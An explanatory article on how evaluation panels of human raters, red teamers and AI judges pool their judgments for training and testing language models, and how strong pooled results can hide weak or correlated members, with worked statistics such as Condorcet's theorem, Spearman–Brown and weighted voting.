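# When a pooled panel of evaluators hides weak or unreliable members

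## How evaluation panels work and what a combined verdict leaves out

An evaluation panel is a group of people or AI models that separately judge the same material or test the same system, and whose judgments are combined into one result. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use panels to train and check their models. Paid raters compare a model's answers, outside specialists try to make it misbehave before release, and other language models grade its output in bulk. The company then acts on the combined result, which is often all it publishes.

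A panel's combined verdict can be sound even when many of its members (the people or models on the panel) are poor judges, because scattered mistakes tend to cancel. If the members make the same mistakes, the verdict can look sound but be wrong. The combined figure alone does not show which is the case. The difference starts to matter once somebody relies on a single member or gives the panel harder material.

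### Raters, red teams and AI judges

Human raters do much of their work in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers start with a model that can already follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing a rater two answers to one prompt and asking which is better, and use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Third, they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. The method takes advantage of the fact that people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

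The reward model learns from raters' choices through a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in a survey for statisticians. If r is the score of an answer, then

P(rater prefers answer X to answer Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for the rater, so a careful expert's choice counts the same as a bored novice's. Liu and colleagues point out that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring this can bias the scores.

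These panels vary greatly in size. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, and they ranked four to nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions to build a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons.

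Members of a red team interact with a model to bring out incorrect or harmful behaviour. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on how to scope, structure or assess these exercises. Some developers recruit domain experts from outside the company, as *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes. Others invite the public, or have one language model generate attacks on another.

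An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs, often those of other models. Researchers put several judges from different companies on a panel to reduce the influence of any one model's quirks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on tasks that included deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AI judges can also replace the human raters in RLHF, so the same judge may help train a model and later help grade it.

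### How separate judgments become one verdict

Pooling means combining members' judgments by a fixed rule. Under a majority vote, the panel's answer is the one most members gave. Kohli's nine judges used majority voting, which suits any task with a short list of possible labels.

Averaging suits graded scores, and human preference datasets often use it. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five raters scored each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that were closest together, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average. If five raters give 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, the procedure keeps the first three and records a 2, meaning the second answer is better. That score doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred the first answer, one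 of them strongly.

Reward-model training pools judgments too, even when each comparison has only one rater and nobody computes an average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that where raters' preferences differ, the standard training formula combines them by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average position on the voters' lists. This rule can overrule a majority. For example, 60 of 100 raters might rank three answers X, Y, Z, while the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. With two points for first place and one for second, Y beats X by 140 points to 120, although 60 raters prefer X to Y. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the training objective as a hidden ballot because developers who choose a formula also choose a voting rule, whether or not they think of it as one.

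Red teams normally count a flaw as found if anyone finds it. This makes sense for a search, because a dangerous behaviour is just as dangerous if only one person in twenty finds it. But the rule also hides members who find nothing. If one person finds twenty flaws and nineteen find none, the list is as long as if twenty people had found one each. A short list is also ambiguous. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the harms a red team brings out depend about as much on which risks its instructions specify as on the model being tested. Few finds in some area may therefore mean that the model is safe there or that the team wasn't told to look.

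Developers also reuse red teamers' attacks as a test and express the result as a rate or a comparison. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model responded more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from human red-teaming and from real use. This comparison of the two models doesn't show whether the attacks came evenly from the whole team or mostly from a few skilled people.

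### Accuracy, agreement and consistency

Three measurements of a panel member are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of items on which a member matches the known answer, which is a correct answer established independently of the panel. Agreement is how often members give the same judgment, right or wrong. Consistency is how often one member repeats its judgment when given the same or an equivalent item again.

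In the invented example below, five raters label six chatbot replies as harmful (H) or safe (S). Reply 6 is reply 1 shown a second time. The agreement column gives the share of each rater's labels that match when compared with those of the other four raters.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (repeat of 1) | Accuracy | Agreement | Consistent on 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | H | S | H | H | S | H | | | |
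| Ada | H | S | S | S | S | H | 4 of 6 | 71% | yes |
| Ben | H | S | S | S | S | H | 4 of 6 | 71% | yes |
| Cleo | S | S | S | S | S | S | 2 of 6 | 54% | yes |
| Dan | H | S | H | H | S | H | 6 of 6 | 54% | yes |
| Eve | S | H | H | S | S | H | 3 of 6 | 50% | no |
| Majority vote | H | S | S | S | S | H | 4 of 6 | | yes |

Dan and Cleo have identical agreement scores, although Dan is right on all six replies and Cleo, who calls every reply safe, is right on only two. Ada and Ben have the highest agreement scores, partly because they agree with each other on every reply, but both are wrong on a third of them. The size of the majority isn't much of a guide to whether the panel is right either. The panel splits 3 to 2 on reply 1 and gets it right, then votes 4 to 1 on reply 4 and gets it wrong. Overall, the majority is right on four of the six replies, which is slightly better than the average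 member and well short of Dan.

Cleo also shows why consistency is not enough. Her answers are perfectly repeatable because she has stopped discriminating. A subtler version occurs in real preference data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rater may always read "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else. Such a rater passes every repeat test. Inconsistency is easier to spot. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

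Developers often report agreement because it is what they can measure. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but this figure does not measure accuracy, because no answer key existed for their preferences. Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, so even a perfectly judged preference may favour a false one. Selection can also raise agreement. HelpSteer3-Preference has an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, which Wang and colleagues attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying scores. The score covers only the judgments left after that removal, so it is a poor guide to how far the original raters agreed.

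### Weak members and dissenting members

Some members are weak because they lack the skill to tell good from bad, even when they try. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, reports how often raters' choices between summaries matched the researchers' own. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Random guessing would have given 50%. The range reflects both difficulty and skill, so it overstates the gap between raters, but its low end is not far above guessing.

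Carelessness is a different fault, since a careless member is able to do the task properly. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who gave 47 points out of 100 to a chatbot reply that only repeated the prompt, and later gave an identical reply 1 point. The researchers suspect that the rater had not read the reply properly the first time.

A consistent bias pushes a panel member's errors in one direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common biases in preference data: raters see longer answers as more helpful, and they prefer fluent wrong answers to halting correct ones. Careless mistakes go in different directions, so they partly cancel when ratings are pooled, but a preference for length doesn't cancel if most of the panel shares it. Adding raters with the same preference only makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

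The last weakness does not show in any one member's record. Ben, in the table, is as accurate as Ada, but he repeats all her errors, so his vote adds nothing to hers. If Ada left, his vote would become useful. Members have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same items more often than they would be if they erred independently. Kohli found all nine AI judges wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A bias that several members share has the same effect as copying.

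This list leaves out disagreeing with the majority because a dissenter can be right, as Dan is on reply 4. Questions of preference may have no single right answer, and dissent on them is common. In a dataset with four raters per pair, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters differed over the better answer on about 39% of pairs, after setting aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that traces such splits to ambiguous wording, differing interpretations and differing values as well as to error.

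Agreement rates alone cannot separate dissent from error, but quality control sometimes relies on them. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the same series from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports that the vendor removed the work of raters who consistently had low agreement with others. This will catch people who click at random. In the table, however, dismissing the three raters with the lowest agreement would keep Ada and Ben and remove Dan. OpenAI's summarization researchers tried a similar approach on real data, leaving out workers with lower agreement rates, and found that it did not improve the reward model.

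### Why developers use panels anyway

The first argument for panels is financial. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. A developer can therefore buy a hundred AI judgments for the price of one human judgment, and even a mediocre panel may be the only affordable way to check a large volume of output. With human raters, cost can be a reason not to pool several judgments on each item. The OpenAI summary team usually bought one judgment per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons, and relied on reward-model training to combine them.

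Pooling also removes individual quirks. When the same team took the most common choice of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, with no change in the raters themselves. Kohli similarly explains that earlier AI panels beat the average individual judge because the judges' quirks cancelled out. How much pooling helps depends on the kind of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI-generated preferences have little noise and more bias. If he is right, adding members should help a human panel more than a panel of AI judges, because averaging does not remove the bias they share.

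For red teams, the main benefit of a panel is coverage. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that practitioners who saw the work as an open-ended search over possible prompts cared most about coverage, diversity and efficiency. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends public participants for a similar reason, as people without training in attacks may expose failures in a language or culture that the experts never considered. Someone who finds a single flaw in a month would score badly on any individual ranking, but they still improve the panel if nobody else would have found that flaw.

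So a developer can have good reasons to keep members who are individually weak, and can get a good result from them. But outsiders usually can't check who contributed what. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice, in which three to five people rate each item and the developer merges their responses into one before releasing the data, usually without the persistent identifiers that would let an outsider follow a rater from item to item. Anyone who wants to know about the members must then infer it from the combined figure, which raises the question of when a good figure justifies any conclusion about the people or models behind it.

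## The mathematics of good results from weak members

A panel can be right far more often than any of its members, and two panels can be equally accurate even if their members differ greatly in skill. Simple arithmetic explains both facts and shows why a panel's high accuracy is weak evidence of how skilled its individual members are.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, state his theorem with five assumptions:

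- There are two possible answers, and exactly one is correct.
- Before anyone votes, each answer is equally likely to be the correct one.
- Every member has the same probability p of choosing correctly.
- Members' votes are independent, so learning that one member is right is no clue to whether another is.
- The panel decides by majority vote.

For a panel with an odd number of members N, the probability P of a correct verdict is the sum of the probabilities of every split in which the correct answer wins:

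P = Σ C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h), for h from (N + 1)/2 to N

Here h is the number of members who are right, and C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose h members out of N. As the panel grows, P rises towards 100% if p is above 50% and falls towards zero if p is below 50%. If p is exactly 50%, a panel of any size is no better than a coin flip.

Three members who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time. Five such members reach 83.7%, eleven reach 92.2% and twenty-one reach 97.4%. Adding two members can change the verdict only if the panel splits by a single vote. A panel of three is wrong by 2 votes to 1 on 18.9% of items, and two new members correct that verdict if both are right, which happens 49% of the time. The panel is right by 2 votes to 1 on 44.1% of items, and the new members overturn that verdict only if both are wrong, which happens 9% of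 the time. They therefore correct 9.3% of all verdicts and wrongly overturn 4.0%, which accounts for the rise from 78.4% to 83.7%.

Independence is the hardest of the five assumptions to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that keeping members apart is not enough, because people who never influence each other can still respond to the same influences. They may see the same misleading evidence, use the same method or work in the same noisy room. On a rating panel, one badly worded instruction can mislead every member.

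Suppose that five items in six are straightforward, and each member gets 80% of these right. The remaining items are misleading, and each member gets only 20% of them right. Within each kind of item, the members err independently. Each member's overall accuracy is still 70%, but a panel of five is right on 79.5% of items, instead of the 83.7% it would reach if errors were independent across all items. Adding members can never raise the panel's accuracy above 83.3%, slightly less than that of five fully independent members, because a very large panel gets almost every straightforward item right and almost every misleading item wrong.

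### Members of unequal accuracy

Condorcet's third assumption, that all members are equally accurate, matters less in a large panel. Grofman and colleagues generalize his theorem to independent members of any accuracy. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if the members' average accuracy is above 50%, and zero if it is below 50%. A large panel can therefore contain many members who are worse than a coin flip and still be right almost every time.

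Small panels can break this rule. If one member is always right and the other two are each right 28% of the time, their average accuracy is 52%. But the majority is wrong whenever both weaker members are wrong, which happens on 51.8% of items, so it is right on only 48.2%. The reverse can also happen. If two members are each right 72% of the time and the third is always wrong, their average accuracy is 48%, but the majority is right 51.8% of the time.

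Panels with the same average accuracy can also perform very differently. *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* (Feld and Grofman, 1984) compares panels of three with an average accuracy of two-thirds. If all three members are equally good, the majority is right 74% of the time. If two are infallible and the third is always wrong, it is right every time. Feld and Grofman prove that when nobody is below 50%, widening the gaps between members without changing their average cannot make the majority less accurate. The review *More, better or different?* (2024) explains that an unequal panel has this advantage because it must include several members who are better than its average, and their influence outweighs the damage done by the weak ones. A surprisingly accurate majority may therefore depend on a few strong members.

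Whether a weak newcomer helps depends on the existing panel. Adding two members who are right 65% of the time to three who are right 70% of the time raises the majority's accuracy from 78.4% to 81.0%, even though it lowers the members' average accuracy. Adding two members who guess at random instead reduces the majority's accuracy to 72.1%. Two newcomers of equal accuracy break even when each is right just over 60% of the time.

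Adding a member who is more accurate than the panel's average can still make the panel less accurate. In one of Feld and Grofman's examples, two members are always right and a third is right half the time, so the majority is never wrong. A fourth member with 90% accuracy is above the panel's 83% average, but now the vote ties 2–2 whenever the two weaker members are both wrong. If a coin flip settles ties, the panel's accuracy drops from 100% to 97.5%.

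### Two panels with the same majority accuracy

If a panel has five independent members who are each right 70% of the time, its majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. This is the sum of the cases where exactly three members are right (30.87% of items), exactly four are right (36.02%), and all five are right (16.81%).

A second panel has three skilled members, each right 81.3% of the time, and two coin-flippers, who guess at random. All five are again independent. If all three skilled members are right, the coin-flippers cannot affect the verdict. If only two are right, the panel reaches the right verdict when at least one coin-flipper guesses correctly, and if only one is right, both coin-flippers must guess correctly.

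| Skilled members who are right | How often | Chance of a correct majority | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.74% | 100% | 53.74% |
| 2 | 37.08% | 75% | 27.81% |
| 1 | 8.53% | 25% | 2.13% |
| 0 | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 83.68% |

The second panel's majority accuracy is also 83.7%. The two panels look identical until somebody changes the membership or relies on one member.

| | Five members at 70% | Three at 81.3%, two coin-flippers |
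|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Average member's accuracy | 70% | 68.8% |
| Majority accuracy after dropping two members | 78.4% (any two) | 90.8% (the two coin-flippers) |
| Share of items with a unanimous vote | 17% | 14% |

Dropping two members from the first panel is a mistake, but dropping the coin-flippers from the second removes almost half of its errors and saves two salaries. A manager who knows only the 83.7% figure cannot tell which panel they have. If the manager of the second panel guesses and dismisses two skilled members, the remaining three are right only about 66% of the time.

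The same uncertainty affects anyone who hands a task to one panel member. Everyone on the first panel is equally good, but members of the second are right either 81.3% or 50% of the time. Publishing the vote counts would help a little, since unanimous votes are slightly more common on the first panel, but a reader would need many items to notice the difference. Scores for each member would distinguish the two panels. They would also allow weighted voting, in which the best rule gives a coin-flipper no weight.

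### Averaged ratings and the Spearman–Brown formula

When members give scores instead of votes, researchers often report reliability. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters. A value of 0 means that the ratings are all noise, and 1 means that raters always give the same score. Single-rater reliability describes the ratings of one typical member, while pooled reliability describes the average of several members' ratings. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the formula that connects the two in 1910:

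R(k) = k × R(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × R(1))

R(1) is the reliability of a single rater and R(k) is the reliability of an average over k raters. The formula follows from treating each rating as the sum of a value that all raters perceive in the item and the rater's own independent noise. With a single-rater reliability of 0.2, the noise has four times the variance of the shared value, since 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Averaging 20 ratings leaves the shared value unchanged but divides the noise variance by 20, from 4 to 0.2. The pooled reliability is then 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83. The formula gives the same result: 20 × 0.2 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4/4.8 = 0.83.

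This improvement is real for anyone who uses the averages. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) studied WordSim-353, a standard set of 353 word pairs that 13 people rated for similarity of meaning. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, while the 13-person average had a reliability of 0.95. They then had new raters repeat the exercise twice, and the two sets of averages agreed at 0.94. They argue that researchers who publish only the single-rater figure make their data look worse than they are, because everyone who uses WordSim-353 as a benchmark uses the averages. *Better Together*, a study of people grading intelligence reports, also found that pooled reliability rose, from 0.50 with two raters to 0.61 with three and 0.90 with fifteen.

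The pooled coefficient is misleading as a description of individual raters. Twenty raters with an individual reliability of 0.2 have a pooled reliability of 0.83, but so do five raters at 0.5 or two at 0.71. If the organization running the panel saves money by having one person rate each item, reliability falls to 0.2 in the first case and only to 0.71 in the last.

Rooney and Clark (2021), in *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance*, met this problem when designing a rating form for the British military. Fifteen experienced dog trainers and handlers watched 16 filmed vehicle searches and scored each dog on 12 behaviours. Their pooled reliability passed the usual threshold of 0.7 for 11 of the 12. For "control", which covered how promptly and how often a dog obeyed, pooled reliability was 0.75, but the single-rater figure was 0.17.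 One pair of raters had a correlation of −0.66, so dogs that one scored as obedient tended to get low marks from the other. The form was meant for handlers who often work alone, and the pooled figure did not measure how reliable one handler's ratings would be. Rooney and Clark warn against drawing conclusions about individual raters from a group's consensus.

Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting both coefficients, as Wong and Paritosh recommend. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* does this for human ratings of AI-written answers to patients' questions about back surgery. For patient safety, reliability was 0.25 for one rater and 0.49 for the average of three. The paper treats its comparisons of different models' safety scores as provisional.

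If a report gives only the pooled coefficient and the number of raters, readers can run the Spearman–Brown formula backwards to recover R(1). But R(1) describes only a typical rater, so it cannot show whether all 15 raters are mediocre or whether 12 are good and three have misunderstood the scale.

### The error of an average

Another piece of algebra shows exactly how bad judgments can produce a good average. Let y be the known answer to one item, x a member's estimate and m the average of all the members' estimates. Each member's error splits into two parts, the error of the average and the member's distance from the average:

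x − y = (m − y) + (x − m)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

mean of (x − y)² = (m − y)² + mean of (x − m)² + 2(m − y) × mean of (x − m)

The last term is zero, because the members' distances above and below their own average cancel. Rearranging what is left gives the identity:

(m − y)² = mean of (x − y)² − mean of (x − m)²

The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their judgments. This holds for every item, whatever the members' skill and whether or not they are independent. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) derives this identity for panels of AI forecasters and credits it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby.

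Suppose two forecasters estimate what share of a chatbot's answers contain a factual error. One says 20% and the other says 80%, while the true figure is 50%. Each is off by 30 points, so their mean squared error is 900. Each is also 30 points from their average of 50%, so the spread is 900 too. The squared error of the average is 900 − 900 = 0. Their combined forecast is perfect, although anyone who relied on either forecaster alone would be badly wrong.

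Now suppose that the two forecasters say 20% and 30%. Their mean squared error is 650, lower than the first pair's, but they err in the same direction and their spread is only 25. Their average of 25% has a squared error of 625, so pooling barely helps and the pooled forecast is much worse than the first pair's.

The spread cannot be negative because it is calculated from squared numbers, so the squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. This is a strong argument for pooling when nobody knows which member to trust. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that the guarantee also covers weighted averages, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) cites an extension to other ways of scoring forecasts, including the logarithmic score. But the average can be worse than the best member.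 If the true figure in the first example were 80%, the second forecaster would be exactly right and the average would be off by 30 points.

That variation also shows why wide disagreement is not evidence of a good average. The spread of the estimates 20% and 80% is 900 whether the truth is 50% or 80%. Anyone can calculate the spread from the estimates alone, but calculating the members' mean squared error requires knowing the true answer. A panel also cannot improve its average simply by recruiting eccentric members, because their errors usually raise the mean squared error as well as the spread.

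### The effective number of votes

The identity applies to one item at a time. Over many items, the benefit of pooling depends on how often members make the same errors. Suppose that k members have errors with the same variance, σ², and that the correlation between any two members' errors is r. The variance of their average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ², so

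variance of the average = (kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²) / k² = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

An average of n independent members would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent members who would carry as much information as the actual panel:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0, n equals k and every vote counts in full. If r is 1, n equals 1, because all the members make identical errors. If r is between 0 and 1, n approaches 1/r as the panel grows but never exceeds it, because when the top and bottom of the fraction are divided by k, the top becomes 1 and the bottom approaches r from above.

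| Error correlation r | 5 members | 20 members | 100 members | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.25, adding 95 members to the first five contributes the equivalent of fewer than one and a half independent votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same conclusion for any set of sources whose errors follow a normal distribution, and called the upper limits "remarkably low". The ceiling applies only to errors that vary from item to item. Any bias that all members share adds to these errors, and *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026) lists it as a separate term in the error of a pooled prediction.

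The formula assumes that all pairs of members have about the same correlation. Kohli checked this for the panel of nine AI judges with a second method, which divides k by the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. That eigenvalue is 1 when the members are uncorrelated and k when they are identical. The two methods gave nearly the same answer, a little over two votes. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. The 21 AI-judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026) amount to about 2.6 effective votes, and the panel outperformed each of them.

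The formula for the effective number of votes is nearly the same as the Spearman–Brown formula, but it treats what raters have in common as error, whereas Spearman–Brown treats it as correct perception of the item. A higher correlation is therefore bad in the first and good in the second. Suppose 20 raters give scores with an average correlation of 0.2. If they correlate because they all recognize quality, their pooled reliability of 0.83 is a sign of a good panel. If they correlate only because they all like long answers, the reliability is still 0.83, but it measures how precisely they have recorded their bias, and their 20 votes are equivalent to only about four independent ones. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which is the case.

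### What the theory cannot settle

None of these formulas supplies the accuracies or error correlations of a real panel. Condorcet's theorem shows what follows if members are right 70% of the time, but their actual accuracy has to be measured. Measuring accuracy or error correlation requires items with known answers, though a modest number can be enough. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 items.

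A majority's accuracy depends on how errors cluster across three or more members at once, as well as on each member's accuracy and the correlations between pairs. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a 2010 result by Kaniovski, who showed that panels with identical member accuracies and pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies.

In an example from Grofman and colleagues, every member of a large panel is right 60% of the time, but on each item each member has a 20% chance of copying one opinion leader instead of thinking independently. The other members are each right 68% of the time when the leader is right, but only 48% of the time when the leader is wrong. If the panel is large enough, its majority will therefore almost always agree with the leader. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 60%, the same as the leader's.

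The correlation between any two followers' errors in this example is only 0.04. Under the formula, such a panel could have up to 25 effective votes, and 25 independent members at 60% would produce a correct majority about 85% of the time. An auditor who checked the members two at a time would find almost no sign of copying. The auditor would need the complete record of each member's vote on each item to discover that one person was deciding every verdict.

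## Statistical methods for finding and weighting weak members

The complete record of a panel's votes can help show how reliable each member is, and whoever runs the panel can then give more weight to the more reliable ones. Statisticians had worked out the basic methods by the early 1980s. Most of these methods assume that members make errors independently of one another, which is often untrue of AI judges.

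### The best weights for known accuracies

Suppose three raters judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful or safe. The two answers are equally likely beforehand, and the raters err independently. One rater, who is 90% accurate, votes "harmful", and the other two, who are each 60% accurate, vote "safe". If the reply is harmful, the first rater is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the reply is safe, the first rater is wrong and the other two are right, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The reply is therefore four times as likely to be harmful as safe, although the majority voted "safe".

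Each rater contributes a factor of p/(1 − p) to this ratio, where p is the rater's accuracy. The 90% rater contributes 9 in favour of "harmful", each 60% rater contributes 1.5 in favour of "safe", and 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the panel's verdict is the answer with the larger total. For every possible pattern of votes, this rule picks the more probable answer, so no other rule can be right more often. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, published the result, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, explored what it means for real groups.

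| Accuracy | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

The best rule gives coin-flippers a weight of zero, so the two on the earlier panel have no effect on the result. It gives a negative weight to a member who is right only 40% of the time, so that member's vote for "safe" counts as evidence for "harmful".

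Shapley and Grofman give the example of a panel with two members who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, so the panel would do better to follow one of its 90% members. Weighting each vote by the member's log-odds of being right raises the panel's accuracy to 92.7%. One 90% member then outweighs all three 60% members together (2.20 against 1.22), so the weaker members affect the result only when the two strong ones disagree. In that case the three break the tie by majority vote, which is more accurate than tossing a coin.

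A member's weight depends only on that member's accuracy, but their influence on the verdict also depends on the other members' weights. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The best member's weight is greater than the other two weights combined, so the best rule is to let that member decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority. Many sets of weights can produce the same verdicts, so small errors in the weights are often harmless. Shapley and Grofman add that a simple majority may be nearly as good as the best rule in a large group.

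### Seeded items with known answers

The most direct way to measure raters' accuracy is to mix questions with known answers, called gold questions or control questions, into their ordinary work. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that raters should not be able to recognize these questions, since a rater who does can make an effort only on them. Similar questions also let analysts weight forecasters by their calibration.

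Telling a mediocre rater from a good one takes more seeded items than one might expect. Suppose a rater passes by getting more than 70% of them right. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a rater with 60% accuracy passes and the chance that one with 80% accuracy fails.

| Seeded items | Correct answers needed | 60% rater passes | 80% rater fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 32% |
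| 20 | 15 | 13% | 20% |
| 50 | 36 | 5% | 6% |
| 100 | 71 | 1% | 1% |

With ten items, the test rejects almost a third of the good raters. With about 50, both error rates fall to roughly 5%. Distinguishing a rater who is 70% accurate from one who is 80% accurate with the same confidence takes about 200 items, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) warns against dismissing people on little evidence, since one unlucky task can produce a high estimated error rate, and a company that fires good workers will find it harder to recruit.

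Every seeded item costs money and takes the place of an item that needed a label. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied this trade-off in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, for tasks in which people estimate quantities such as prices. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports the resulting rule of thumb: when seeded items are the only evidence of quality, their number should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Someone who labels 2,500 items would see 50 seeded ones, enough to tell 60% accuracy from 80%, but someone who labels 100 would see only ten. The rule is meant to make the combined estimate accurate, so it does not guarantee a fair verdict on each worker. The same paper notes that a small pool of seeded items is a problem because workers come to recognize and flag the repeats.

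Preference data are harder to check because even careful raters often disagree. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model a rater who either judges a pair properly or picks an answer at random. They conclude that seeded pairs should look like ordinary ones and have a highly certain answer. A simple calculation shows why certainty matters. If 95% of careful raters prefer the same answer, eight such pairs are enough to tell a careful rater from a random one with an error rate of about 5%. If only 60% prefer it, the same test takes more than 250 pairs. In experiments on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants, these questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which test whether people follow an instruction. But obvious pairs don't catch unskilled raters, who may do well on them and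 badly on subtle ones.

Even a good set of seeded items gives only an estimate of accuracy, and the log-odds formula can magnify errors in that estimate. A member with 80% accuracy has an 11% chance of getting all of ten seeded items right. The estimated accuracy is then 100% and the weight is infinite, so that member would overrule the rest of the panel. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse a safer weight for small samples, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight can never exceed 0.5, which also limits how much the panel can benefit from an outstanding member. The log-odds weights become safe to use with more data. For five members with 80% accuracy, one of Berend and Kontorovich's bounds guarantees with 95% confidence that every log-odds weight is within 0.5 of its correct value once each member has answered about 2,700 seeded items.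 The bound is conservative, and a rougher calculation with the normal distribution gives about 170.

### Recovering accuracy from agreement

Surprisingly, it is sometimes possible to work out members' accuracies without any known answers. Take judges who give yes-or-no verdicts on a balanced set of items, make mistakes independently, and are equally accurate on both kinds of item. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, their rate of agreement is

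a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

*Towards Group Learning* (2022) uses this formula for judges who grade experts by comparing the experts' answers with their own. A judge with 60% accuracy would see a 90% expert as only 58% accurate, because the judge's own errors look like the expert's. Multiplying out and rearranging gives a more convenient form:

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

If p is the probability that a judge is correct, 2p − 1 measures the judge's skill on a scale where a coin-flipper scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. One pair of judges gives one equation with two unknowns, which has no unique solution. Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns.

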